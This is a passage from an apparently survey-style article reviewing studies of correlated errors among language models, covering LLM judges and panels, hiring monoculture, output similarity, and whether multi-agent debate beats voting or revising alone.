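None of this theory describes AI agents that read and respond to one another's reasoning. The calculations for several employers or screens, including Mossé's bounds, assume that the components decide independently. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, the second firm sees which candidate the first firm hired, but not why. In the pipelines of Dwork and colleagues, a later stage's decision depends on who is in the team but doesn't use the earlier stage's assessment of them.

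The reasons one component gives can change a later component's standards for a particular person. In the example of the three screens, the second applicant had an 80% chance at each. If the first screener passes this applicant but writes down a doubt that lowers the chance at the next two screens to 70%, the overall chance falls from 51% to 39%, and the gap to the first applicant grows from 22 points to 34. If the comment instead clears up a misunderstanding and raises the later chances to 90%, the overall chance is 65% and the gap is 8 points. Finding out which will happen requires experiments on whole chains of agents, because the later screeners might be perfectly fair when tested on résumés without comments.

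## Measurements of how often AI models make the same mistake

When two language models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they choose the same wrong answer far more often than if they guessed at random. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using answers from two public leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on fixed sets of questions. Stanford University's leaderboard, Helm, covered 71 models and 14,042 questions, and one run by the company Hugging Face covered 349 models and 12,032 questions. Each model answered alone, so none could copy another.

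On Helm, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices among them would have matched 33% of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had nine wrong options, the models matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because wrong options are rarely equally tempting. Suppose 70% of the models that get a question wrong choose one option and 15% choose each of the other two. Any two of these models will then match about 54% of the time, even if they have nothing else in common. The measure also leaves out how often two models get the same question wrong.

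Differences between pairs of models are more informative, since every pair faced the same questions. On the Hugging Face data, two models from the same company agreed on their errors about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, and two with the same base architecture about 8 points more often. More accurate models also agreed more often. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed over 13 points more often on Helm than two models of average accuracy, and 5 points more often on Hugging Face. Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 had no published connection that Kim and colleagues knew of, but both were wrong on about 3,000 Helm questions and gave different answers to only about four of them.

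Raw agreement between accurate models is high even when their errors are unrelated, because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore subtract the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected from two unrelated models with the same accuracy. Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. If they were unrelated, both would be right 81% of the time and pick the same wrong option 0.3% of the time, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.813. If they actually match on 90% of questions, $\kappa$ is 0.46. The full version of the measure uses the probability that each model gives to every option, not just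 its top choice.

Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. On two sets of hard questions, the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. This result is only partly independent of Kim and colleagues' finding, because both studies used data from the same Hugging Face leaderboard. But Kim and colleagues also found the trend on Helm and when 20 models rated résumés.

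### When one model grades another

Shared mistakes distort the grades that models give one another. If a model acting as judge would give a wrong answer itself, it will mark that answer correct when another model gives it. On Helm, Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each company as a judge and compared its marks with the real answers. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had itself got wrong.

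Goel and colleagues found a similar preference with nine judges and 39 models. The judges had no answer key and used their own knowledge to decide whether written answers were correct. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, even though the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions. Across all nine judges, models that made mistakes similar to the judge's got higher marks than their accuracy warranted. The correlation between similarity and marks, after adjusting for accuracy, ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. A judge from another company can therefore still favor a model if the two make similar mistakes.

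### Nine judges worth about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested whether a panel of judges avoids the problem. The panel had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On two sets of 1,000 items, MNLI and SNLI, the judges decided whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. On a third set, AlphaNLI, they chose the more likely of two explanations. A hundred people had already labelled each item in these three sets, and Kohli counted their most common label as correct. In a fourth test, RewardBench, the judges chose the better of two chatbot answers.

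On MNLI, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. By the effective-votes formula, nine such judges are worth 2.18 independent ones. The other sets gave similar results:

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Accuracy of the panel's majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
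| Predicted accuracy if errors were independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The panel matched its best judge on MNLI and did worse on every other dataset. All nine judges chose the same label for 319 MNLI items, and 29 of those labels (9.1%) were wrong. If the judges' errors had been independent, the error rate on such items would have been about 0.02%. Weighting the judges by their accuracy raised the panel's score on MNLI by only 0.2 points.

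Some of the "right" answers in the first three tests are debatable. At least 80 of the 100 people agreed on only 179 of the MNLI items. On many others, a judge could be marked wrong for siding with a large minority, and nine judges might do so together because they all read "contradiction" more broadly than most people do. But ambiguity can't explain most of the result. The panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 clearer items, and even less on RewardBench, where the correct choice doesn't depend on a poll.

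The comparison with the best judge is also somewhat unfair to the panel, because nobody knows which judge is best until they have been scored. Qwen3-32B was the best on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best on SNLI. Someone who chose Claude for MNLI because of its SNLI score would have got 68.3%, well below the panel's 72.0%. The average judge scored 67.5% on MNLI, so using the panel instead of a judge picked at random would have gained about 4.5 points on average.

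Kohli also estimated how a panel of people would do by drawing ten labels per item from the original hundred. Ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, which implies an average correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16. The models' average correlation on the same three sets was 0.33 to 0.39. But this method treats people as interchangeable, so it would miss any two annotators who tend to misread items in the same way.

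### A vote on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions, including newer models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right on 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

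Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting doesn't help because the models fail on the same questions. Their result depends partly on which models voted. The weakest model scored 57.7%, and its vote counted as much as Gemini's. The panel still did better than 11 of its 15 members and beat the average member's score of 74.6% by almost ten points.

At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. Each question had four options, so at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time. The figure therefore doesn't support Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that the group "knows" nearly every answer but can't find it by voting.

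A few of the questions were also unfair. Some asked about a legal document the models had not seen, one depended on a court ruling too recent for their training data, and one had an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)". Every model tends to fail such questions, which makes their errors look more alike.

### Panels that beat their best member

An influential earlier study had come out in favour of panels. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, combined three small models, Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, and compared the panel with GPT-4, then the usual choice of judge. The judges had to decide whether a model's answer to a factual question matched a reference answer. The scores below measure agreement with human annotators beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect:

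| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Best member of the panel | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel also cost about one seventh as much to run as GPT-4. GPT-4 scored lower partly because of its instructions. On Natural Questions, telling it not to overthink raised its score from 0.627 to 0.725.

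Verga and colleagues mainly compared their panel with GPT-4, but the panel also beat its own best member on two of the three sets of questions. Its ranking of chatbots also correlated more closely with human users' ranking than its best members' rankings did (0.917 against 0.883). The margins on the factual questions are tiny, but they show that a panel can beat every member. Kohli reconciles the two studies by saying that Verga and colleagues compared their panel with the average judge, which a panel beats easily, but that isn't quite accurate. The panel's three small judges were close in ability, and none was best on every set. By contrast, one of Kohli's judges was much better than the others on SNLI, and an equal vote let the others outvote it.

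*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested 32 judges on the same three collections of human-labelled items as Kohli. By Kohli's method of counting, the larger panel was worth between 1.97 and 2.23 votes, so adding more than twenty judges brought no gain.

Li and colleagues also measured how closely a panel matches the full split of human labels, not just whether it names the most popular one. If 60 of 100 people choose one label, 30 a second and 10 a third, the panel should reproduce those proportions. The labels of a few randomly chosen people give a rough estimate of the split, with an expected squared error inversely proportional to the number of people. On MNLI, one random person has an expected squared error of 0.454. The 32 models had an error of 0.197, about the same as 2.3 people. On the other two datasets, the models matched 3.8 and 3.4 people. Li and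 colleagues estimate that an unlimited number of similar models would match only 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7 people on the three datasets.

Choosing the members more carefully did help. Li and colleagues scored every possible panel of five or seven judges on these three sets and on a fourth, in which the judges labelled online comments as toxic or not. The panel made up of the most accurate individual judges was never the best, because the strong judges duplicated one another. Replacing one or two of its members raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.7 percentage points. To form the most varied panels that were still more accurate than the originals, Li and colleagues replaced judges ranked between first and sixth in accuracy with judges ranked between 15th and 32nd.

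These gains are probably somewhat overstated. Li and colleagues used the same 1,000 items to choose the best of thousands of panels and to measure its performance, so they partly selected for luck. A repeat on the full collections, with six of the judges replaced, again found panels that were both more accurate and more varied. Turkmen and colleagues similarly found that complementary models make a slightly better panel than the most accurate ones.

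### Repeated runs and different families

Running one model several times is the easiest way to form a panel, but it adds very little to a single run. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 models. The models approved or rejected factual claims, solutions to mathematics problems, computer programs, and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Each model voted on every item once at temperature zero and three times at 0.7.

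Li and Hai report correlations between hidden scores ($\rho$ in the one-factor model). The median was 1.00 between repeated runs of one model, so the runs were close to exact copies. The average was about 0.6 between freely downloadable models from different families. For models that are right 80% of the time, 0.6 corresponds to about 0.37 on Kohli's scale, which roughly agrees with Kohli's 0.391, although the two studies used different tasks and mostly different models.

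*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) found the same contrast in a simulated betting market. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, bet on which of two answers to a question was true. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, which makes ten copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The answer the market favoured was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy. Using 5, 20 or 40 copies made no clear difference.

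The copies saw the current market price before they bet, so some of this correlation may come from influence. But Begin and colleagues also ran four small models separately, and the average correlation was 0.68 between two runs of the same model and 0.40 between runs of two different models. Giving ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered their correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 and raised the effective number of forecasters from about 1.6 to 2.1. This increase was nearly as large as the one from using different models, and there was no measurable loss of accuracy.

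### Deciding how many votes to require

A majority isn't always the right bar for approval. Suppose three judges each approve 80% of good proposals and 25% of bad ones, and err independently. Add the percentage of good proposals rejected to the percentage of bad ones accepted, with a weight on the second that reflects how common and how costly bad proposals are:

| Votes needed | Good proposals rejected | Bad proposals accepted | Loss with weight 1 | Loss with weight 4 |
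|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of three | 10.4% | 15.6% | 26 | 73 |
| All three | 48.8% | 1.6% | 50 | 55 |

The best voting rule depends on how much each kind of error matters and how correlated the judges' votes are. If accepting a bad proposal and rejecting a good one matter equally, majority rule is better. If accepting a bad proposal matters four times as much, requiring all three votes is better. But if the judges are copies that always vote alike, both rules reject 20% of good proposals and accept 25% of bad ones.

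Li and Hai measured how much voting improves when the rule accounts for the severity of different mistakes and for correlations between models' errors. They estimated every model's error rates and the correlations from half of the items, used them to choose a voting rule, and tested the rule on the other half, with severity weights from a quarter to 4. Majority voting had an average loss of 60.25. Choosing the voting threshold according to severity, while assuming independent errors, reduced the loss to 52.50, and also accounting for correlations reduced it to 50.77. The last two methods chose different thresholds in 41% of cases, but more than four fifths of the total improvement came from accounting for severity. An organisation that uses a panel would therefore gain most by deciding which kind of mistake is worse, which doesn't require knowing how the models' errors correlate.

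### Applicants whom every firm turns down

Kim and colleagues also tested how correlated errors could affect job seekers. They had 20 models rate 60 real résumés against job descriptions, then simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. Even when 20 firms used 20 different models, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. That share would have been 0.3% if the firms had chosen at random and 75% if they had all used the same model.

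Some of the résumés were probably poor matches for the job, so the 20% does not measure injustice. Random choice is again a very weak comparison because it ignores merit.

A second simulation gave each firm one job to fill and let applicants choose among their offers. Kim and colleagues measured applicants' quality by their own ratings of the résumés. Firms hired the fewest of the best applicants when they all used the same randomly chosen model, as the theory of monoculture predicts. They did best when they used the latest model from each of five companies. Those models were more alike than models picked at random, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety.

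The simulation also agreed with Peng and Garg's theory about applicants. When all firms used one model, applicants who found a job got a firm higher on their list, and sending many applications helped less. Someone who applied to 30 firms was about twice as likely to find a job as someone who applied to one, compared with seven times as likely when firms chose at random.

### Similar answers to open questions

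Models can also give similar responses to requests that have no wrong answer. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sent each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a product description, to 25 models, 50 times per model. They measured the similarity of responses by comparing their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Identical texts score 1. In 79% of combinations of model and request, the model's responses had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair of models. Responses to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

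Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that responses to unrelated requests are a poor baseline, because any two sensible responses to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary. Using responses from the original study, they measured the similarity between pairs of responses to the same request that used different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. In one of the tests by Jiang and colleagues, 61% of responses to the same request scored above 0.8. That is two to three times the new baseline, so the models do repeat ideas, but much less than the comparison with unrelated requests implied.

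The best-known example in the original study was the request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues described two main groups of responses, one about a river and one about a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the responses of 43 of the original models, and found a river in 90% and weaving in 3%. In a new sample from 15 more recent models, 81% of responses used a river. The responses were more concentrated than two equal groups would be, although many rarer metaphors also appeared. Neither study had a reliable sample of human responses. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models' frequent use of the metaphor may reflect human habit.

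Schaeffer and colleagues also found that rewording the request made the responses more varied. For example, telling the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery reduced the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the responses that the labelling model could classify. This prompt did not clearly raise the number of different ideas. Better prompts may help a group of agents brainstorm, but using models from several companies does not ensure a wide range of ideas.

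### Why models share mistakes

The difficulty of the questions appears to explain only a small part of the correlation between models' errors. Kohli grouped the items by how much people disagreed about them, then shuffled each judge's errors within each group. This preserves only the correlation that comes from difficulty, as measured by human disagreement. The average correlation on MNLI fell from 0.391 to 0.06. Goel and colleagues likewise found that models were only slightly more alike on harder questions.

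However, questions that are easy for people may be hard for models. A trick question that fools every model but few people would count as easy in Kohli's test, so difficulty would not seem to explain the correlation it causes. These results therefore rule out difficulty for humans as the main cause, but certain questions could still mislead language models in particular.

Faulty answer keys can also make accurate models look alike. Suppose the key is wrong for 2% of four-option questions, and two models make unrelated errors. If each model answers 60% of questions correctly, they will give the same answer on 35% of the questions where both are marked wrong, which is close to chance. If each answers 95% correctly, they will match on 87%, because on most of those questions both models gave the correct answer and the key was wrong. This can't explain much of the trend that Goel and colleagues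 found, since even a strong model like Llama 3.1 70B got only about half of their questions right. It is a bigger concern for tests on which the best models score above 90%.

Shared origins explain some of the similarity. Kim and colleagues found more agreement within companies and architectures, but most of the correlation remains between models from different companies. In Kohli's panel, the two pairs of judges from the same family had correlations of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for pairs from different families. The three most similar pairs each combined judges from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. After adjusting for ability and type of task, Li and Hai found no clear effect of family on how often models wrongly approved the same bad items.

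Models from different companies may be similar because their developers train on much of the same text, or because they train on text that other companies' models wrote. Jiang and colleagues raise both possibilities but could not test them, because most developers don't publish their training data.

Training methods may also matter. Developers usually train a model first on example answers and then on pairs of answers, teaching it to favour the one in each pair that human or AI raters preferred. Begin and colleagues compared versions of Tulu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, before and after this preference training. The correlation between copies of the same version rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for the small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 for the large one. The large model's accuracy also rose, from 68% to 78%.

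Begin and colleagues conclude that markets of AI models will become more uniform as the models become more aligned, but they compared each model only with copies of itself. Two companies' models could each become more consistent while still making different mistakes. Preference training makes a model's answers less random, so its copies are bound to make the same mistakes more often. Lowering the sampling temperature has the same effect. In their tests, reducing it from 1.0 to 0.3 raised the correlation between copies of Llama from 0.54 to 0.85.

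Goel and colleagues studied models from different developers and found that the tendency of more accurate models to make similar mistakes was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. This training often includes preference training, but they did not isolate the effect of that step, and instruction-trained models differ from others in more than one way.

In Kohli's test, step-by-step reasoning made the judges less independent. When they reasoned before answering, their average correlation on MNLI rose from 0.391 to 0.456 and the panel's accuracy fell from 72.0% to 69.2%.

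## Experiments on discussion among AI agents when there is a right answer

Kohli's nine judges answered separately, and their shared mistakes limited what a vote could achieve. Discussion might do better, because one agent with a good argument could persuade several others that they are wrong, whereas in a vote they would outvote it.

How much discussion seems to help depends on the comparison. A group that debates for three rounds will often beat one agent that answers once, but the group has more agents and more attempts. Comparing the debate with a vote on the agents' first answers controls for the number of agents. To control for the number of attempts as well, a researcher has to let each agent revise its answer alone before the vote. Choi and colleagues found that a vote on separate answers usually beat debate.

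### Groups of stronger and weaker models

Wynn and colleagues made the same comparison with groups of three agents, built from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Alone, these models answered 83%, 56% and 34% of general exam questions correctly. Each group debated for two rounds and then voted. The table gives the accuracy of a vote on the first answers, followed by that of a vote after the debate:

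| Group | Common sense | General exam | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral | 74.6% → 72.4% | 82.8% → 80.8% | 93.4% → 93.0% |
| One GPT-4o-mini, two Llama | 66.2% → 64.4% | 65.0% → 68.0% | 88.4% → 92.8% |
| One of each | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |
| Three Llama | 63.0% → 58.6% | 61.6% → 57.8% | 87.6% → 84.2% |
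| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |

Wynn and colleagues tested ten groups, with 100 questions per test and five runs. Debate lowered accuracy in 21 of the 30 combinations of group and test. Accuracy fell for all ten groups on common sense, but for only four on school mathematics. Most of the changes are within the margin of error, so the overall pattern is better evidence than any single result.

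A weak member harmed groups most when the other agents were not very strong either. Three Llama agents lost about 4 percentage points on average by debating. Replacing one of them with Mistral roughly doubled the loss, and the mixed group scored below a single Llama agent on all three tests. Replacing one of three GPT-4o-mini agents with Mistral turned an average change of almost zero into a loss of about 1.5 points, which is too small to be sure of. The evidence that debate can harm a group with a stronger majority therefore comes mainly from the Llama groups.

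Mixing models also produced some gains. A group of one GPT-4o-mini agent and two Llama agents improved by 3 points on the exam and by more than 4 on mathematics, presumably because the stronger agent persuaded the others. But GPT-4o-mini alone scored 82.6% and 93.2% on those tests, so anyone who knew it was the best model would have done better using it alone.

Agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when neither of the others agreed with it. To test whether they were putting agreement ahead of accuracy, Wynn and colleagues told them to maximise their payoff, which was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Agents didn't clearly abandon fewer right answers as a result, and in many cases they abandoned more. They may have been trying to be right all along and have taken the others' agreement as evidence, as in Estornell and Liu's theory.

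### A second attempt without the others

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, compared debate with revision alone. They ran ten copies of one small model at a time for three rounds, and every copy gave its first answer alone. The next two rounds took one of three forms:

- In a debate, each copy read the answers, stated confidence and shortened reasoning of the other nine.
- In revision alone, each copy saw only its own previous answer and an instruction to reconsider it.
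- In a control condition, each copy read reasoning about unrelated problems. This tested whether the content of the other copies' messages mattered or only the presence of more text.

All three forms ended with a vote among the ten copies. The mathematics test used school problems with unusually large numbers, and the exam covered college physics, college mathematics, logic, econometrics and accounting. Final accuracy was as follows:

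| | One copy, one answer | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Revision alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Mathematics, Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| Mathematics, Ministral 3 8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| Exam, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Exam, Llama 3.1 8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |
| Exam, Ministral 3 8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |

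Debate more than doubled Qwen's accuracy on mathematics compared with a single answer. But Qwen did slightly better still by revising alone, so the improvement did not come from the exchange of views. Revising alone beat debate in all six rows, though the gaps are small except for Ministral on mathematics, and those for Llama are within the margin of error. Qwen's mathematics test had 1,017 problems, but every other row used only 100 questions, so Qwen's six-point gap on the exam is about six questions.

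On mathematics, Qwen did better after reading about unrelated problems than after reading other copies' work on the same problem. Bertalanič and Fortuna suggest that useful arithmetic steps may have carried over. Another possible reason is that unrelated reasoning can't draw ten copies to the same wrong answer. On average, 84% of the copies gave the most common answer after a debate, compared with 71% after unrelated reasoning, so the debaters' votes were probably less independent.

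The most striking result, Ministral's sharp decline on mathematics, is also the least reliable. Bertalanič and Fortuna limited each answer to 350 tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. On the exam, this limit made 82% of Ministral's answers unreadable during debate, because the copies wrote more after reading the others' answers and reached the limit before finishing. Bertalanič and Fortuna raised the exam limit to 1,024 tokens but kept 350 for mathematics, and they acknowledge that the limit caused much of Ministral's apparent decline.

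They also measured how often a group failed to choose a right answer that one of its members had found. After the mathematics debates, at least one Qwen copy had the right answer on 64.5% of problems, but the group chose it on only 58.8%. For Llama the figures were 48.7% and 39.3%. The gaps on the exam were larger, up to 24 points, but they mean less because each question had four options, so at least one of ten copies guessing at random would pick the right answer 94% of the time.

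Some right answers also disappeared during the discussion. At least one Qwen debater had the right answer on 66.3% of the mathematics problems after the second round, but on 64.5% after the third. Among copies that revised alone, the share rose from 70.0% to 70.3%. For Ministral, revision alone succeeded where debate failed in 100 cases. In 56 of them, most of the ten copies had been right before the debate started. The token limit may explain part of that loss.

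Debate can fail to make a group more accurate even when agents are more likely to correct a wrong answer than to abandon a right one, because a more accurate group has more right answers to lose. On the exam, Qwen copies with a wrong answer corrected it 18.9% of the time after reading the others' responses, while copies with a right answer abandoned it 12.9% of the time. If 60% of the copies are right beforehand, the group gains $0.4\times18.9\approx7.6$ percentage points and loses $0.6\times12.9\approx7.7$.

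Debate used from just over 2 to 3.4 times as many tokens as having the agents revise their answers alone. For Qwen and Llama, nearly all the extra tokens came from reading. On mathematics, ten Qwen copies wrote about 2,400 tokens per problem either way, but read about 15,800 in a debate and 3,100 when they revised alone.

### Separating conformity from second thoughts

An agent that changes its answer after reading others' answers might have changed it anyway. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, measured how often this happens. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 questions from a demanding multiple-choice exam, and the researchers followed up on 1,040 questions on which the copies had disagreed. Each copy answered these questions again under three conditions, starting from the same first answer each time: reconsidering alone, seeing the others' answers, and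 seeing both their answers and their reasoning.

Comparing the three responses sorts the 5,200 pairs of agent and question into five categories:

| Response | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its answer when reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 37% |
| Kept its answer alone, but adopted another agent's answer after seeing the answers | 960 | 18% |
| Kept its answer until it also saw the reasoning, then adopted another agent's answer | 487 | 9% |
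| Kept its answer in all three conditions | 1,687 | 32% |
| Other | 143 | 3% |

Hao and colleagues call the first category instability and the second strict conformity. Of the 3,277 agents that kept their answer when alone, 29% conformed in this sense. Counting every change after the agents saw one another's answers would have given a rate of 47%, but more than half of the agents counted this way also changed their answer when they saw no other agent's answer.

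The instruction to reconsider causes some of the instability. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o changed 9% of its answers when simply asked to answer again and 17% when asked to reconsider. How often answers change also depends heavily on the model. On questions where copies of the same model disagreed, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers when reconsidering alone, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%.

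Even the strict measure probably includes some chance changes, because each agent reconsidered alone only once. GPT-4o's answers to identical requests vary, so an agent might keep its answer in that one trial and switch to another agent's answer in the next by chance. Hao and colleagues would count that switch as conforming.

The effect on accuracy was different for individuals and for the group. On the disputed questions, the agents were right 36.9% of the time at first, 42.2% after reconsidering alone and 45.9% after reading the others' reasoning. Over all 4,900 questions, however, voting gave:

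| Procedure | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 75.13% | 700 |
| Vote on the first answers | 76.22% | 3,500 |
| Reconsider alone, then vote | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| See the others' answers, then vote | 77.18% | 4,522 |
| See the others' answers and reasoning, then vote | 77.35% | 7,019 |

Debate in which agents shared their full reasoning beat a vote on their first answers by about one percentage point, but agents gained as much by reconsidering alone. When agents read each other's reasoning instead of reconsidering alone, 107 group answers changed from wrong to right and 107 changed from right to wrong.

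Discussion can raise the average accuracy of individual agents without changing the result of a majority vote. If three of five agents are right and persuade the other two, average accuracy rises from 60% to 100%, but the majority was already right. Discussion makes majority votes more accurate only if it turns wrong majorities into right ones more often than the reverse.

### What changes an agent's answer

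Wrong answers can spread even when no speaker gives them. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) compared repeated text containing a wrong answer with statements from separate speakers. At the lowest dose, the text moved the model 91.6% of the time, while one named speaker did so 51.3% of the time. At a dose of six, the figures were 74.7% and 62.7%. Much of what looks like deference to other agents may therefore be a response to any answer that appears in the prompt. If so, hiding agents' names in a debate would not remove the effect.

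Agents are more likely to adopt a peer's wrong answer when it comes with an argument, even a false one. Hao and colleagues gave agents a wrong answer from a single peer in 500 cases and varied how the peer presented it. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 64% of the time when it came with no explanation and 87% of the time when it came with a plausible but false argument. The rate rose from 20% to 37% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 23% to 54% for Qwen3-Plus. Text that sounded like reasoning but solved nothing had no consistent effect. Compared with asserting that the answer was correct, it raised GPT-4o's rate from 65% to 78% but lowered DeepSeek's from 24% to 12%.

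These rates are much higher than one should expect in an ordinary debate. Hao and colleagues chose questions on which GPT-4o had already shown signs of being easily misled, which also makes GPT-4o look worse than the other two models. They also told each agent that its previous answer was correct, although this was true in only about half the cases. The increase when a false argument accompanies the answer is more informative than the absolute rates because it appeared in all three models.

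An answer also has to be plausible to a model to influence it. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that every frontier model it tested conformed, but mainly to answers close to the model's own. More distant answers had a negligible effect. Increasing the number of other participants from five to ten often made little difference, and in many cases five had more influence than ten. These results on group size fit poorly with the simplest version of Estornell and Liu's theory, in which each further answer multiplies the evidence for a concept.

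### When right answers pull harder

If right answers persuaded agents more than wrong ones, discussion could help even when the majority was wrong at first. El and colleagues found that right answers tended to be more persuasive in their simulated groups of 32 agents. The groups debated for eight rounds, and each message stated a position and one reason for it. The researchers ran each group on one of four models and labelled some connections between agents as friendly and others as unfriendly.

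They then fitted a version of the conformity equation with separate strengths for neighbours that were right and neighbours that were wrong. In the fitted equation, a friendly neighbour had 11% to 17% more influence when its answer was right than when it was wrong, depending on the model. The agents couldn't look up who was right, so the difference presumably came from better reasons in the messages or from right answers fitting better with what the model already knew.

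An advantage of this size can decide a close split but can't overcome a large wrong majority. If each right agent pulls 15% harder, 15 of them slightly outweigh 17 wrong ones ($15\times1.15=17.25$), but 14 don't outweigh 18 ($14\times1.15=16.1$). The equation also includes the agents' own inclinations, so a group can still recover from a worse start than 15 against 17.

Accuracy rose most clearly in the groups that used Gemma 3n, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.5-9B. But El and colleagues compared the groups only with their own first answers, not with agents that revised alone. They acknowledge that the groups probably benefited from the extra computation. In experiments by Bertalanič and Fortuna and by Hao and colleagues, a second attempt without discussion produced similar gains.

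Hao and colleagues also found that agents switched to right answers more often than to wrong ones, after accounting for how many other agents supported each side. After seeing only the others' answers, wrong agents adopted an available right answer 33% of the time, and right agents adopted a wrong one 24% of the time. This didn't lead to better group decisions because many wrong agents had no right peer to learn from. Among the agents that were wrong and kept their answer when alone, 49% had no peer with the right answer, and only 11% faced a majority that was right.

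In a further test, Hao and colleagues controlled how many of an agent's four peers were right:

| Peers with the right answer | Agent's accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.6% |
| One | 14.0% |
| Two | 61.2% |
| Three | 89.2% |

Having just one right answer among four helped a little, but the agent still usually ended up wrong. Whether debate helps therefore depends a great deal on how accurate the agents are beforehand and whether they make the same mistakes. When most models choose the same wrong option, as they often do, debate gives them few chances to correct it.

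The same process operates when no answer is correct. El and colleagues also had groups discuss 20 political statements, with agents playing people of varied backgrounds and political views. With three of the four models, the groups' opinions drifted to the right over the rounds. El and colleagues describe this as evidence that interaction can amplify political bias. However, a group that starts out leaning left becomes more balanced by moving right, so a drift doesn't always make a group more one-sided. With only 20 statements, the direction of the drift may depend on which ones the researchers chose.

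Most of these groups used small models. El and colleagues also ran groups of 64 agents, half using GPT-5.6 Sol and half using DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A version of their equation predicted these agents' next answers about as well as it did for the small models. Larger, more capable and more varied groups may therefore follow similar dynamics, but this test did not measure whether discussion improved the answers.

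### When each agent holds different evidence

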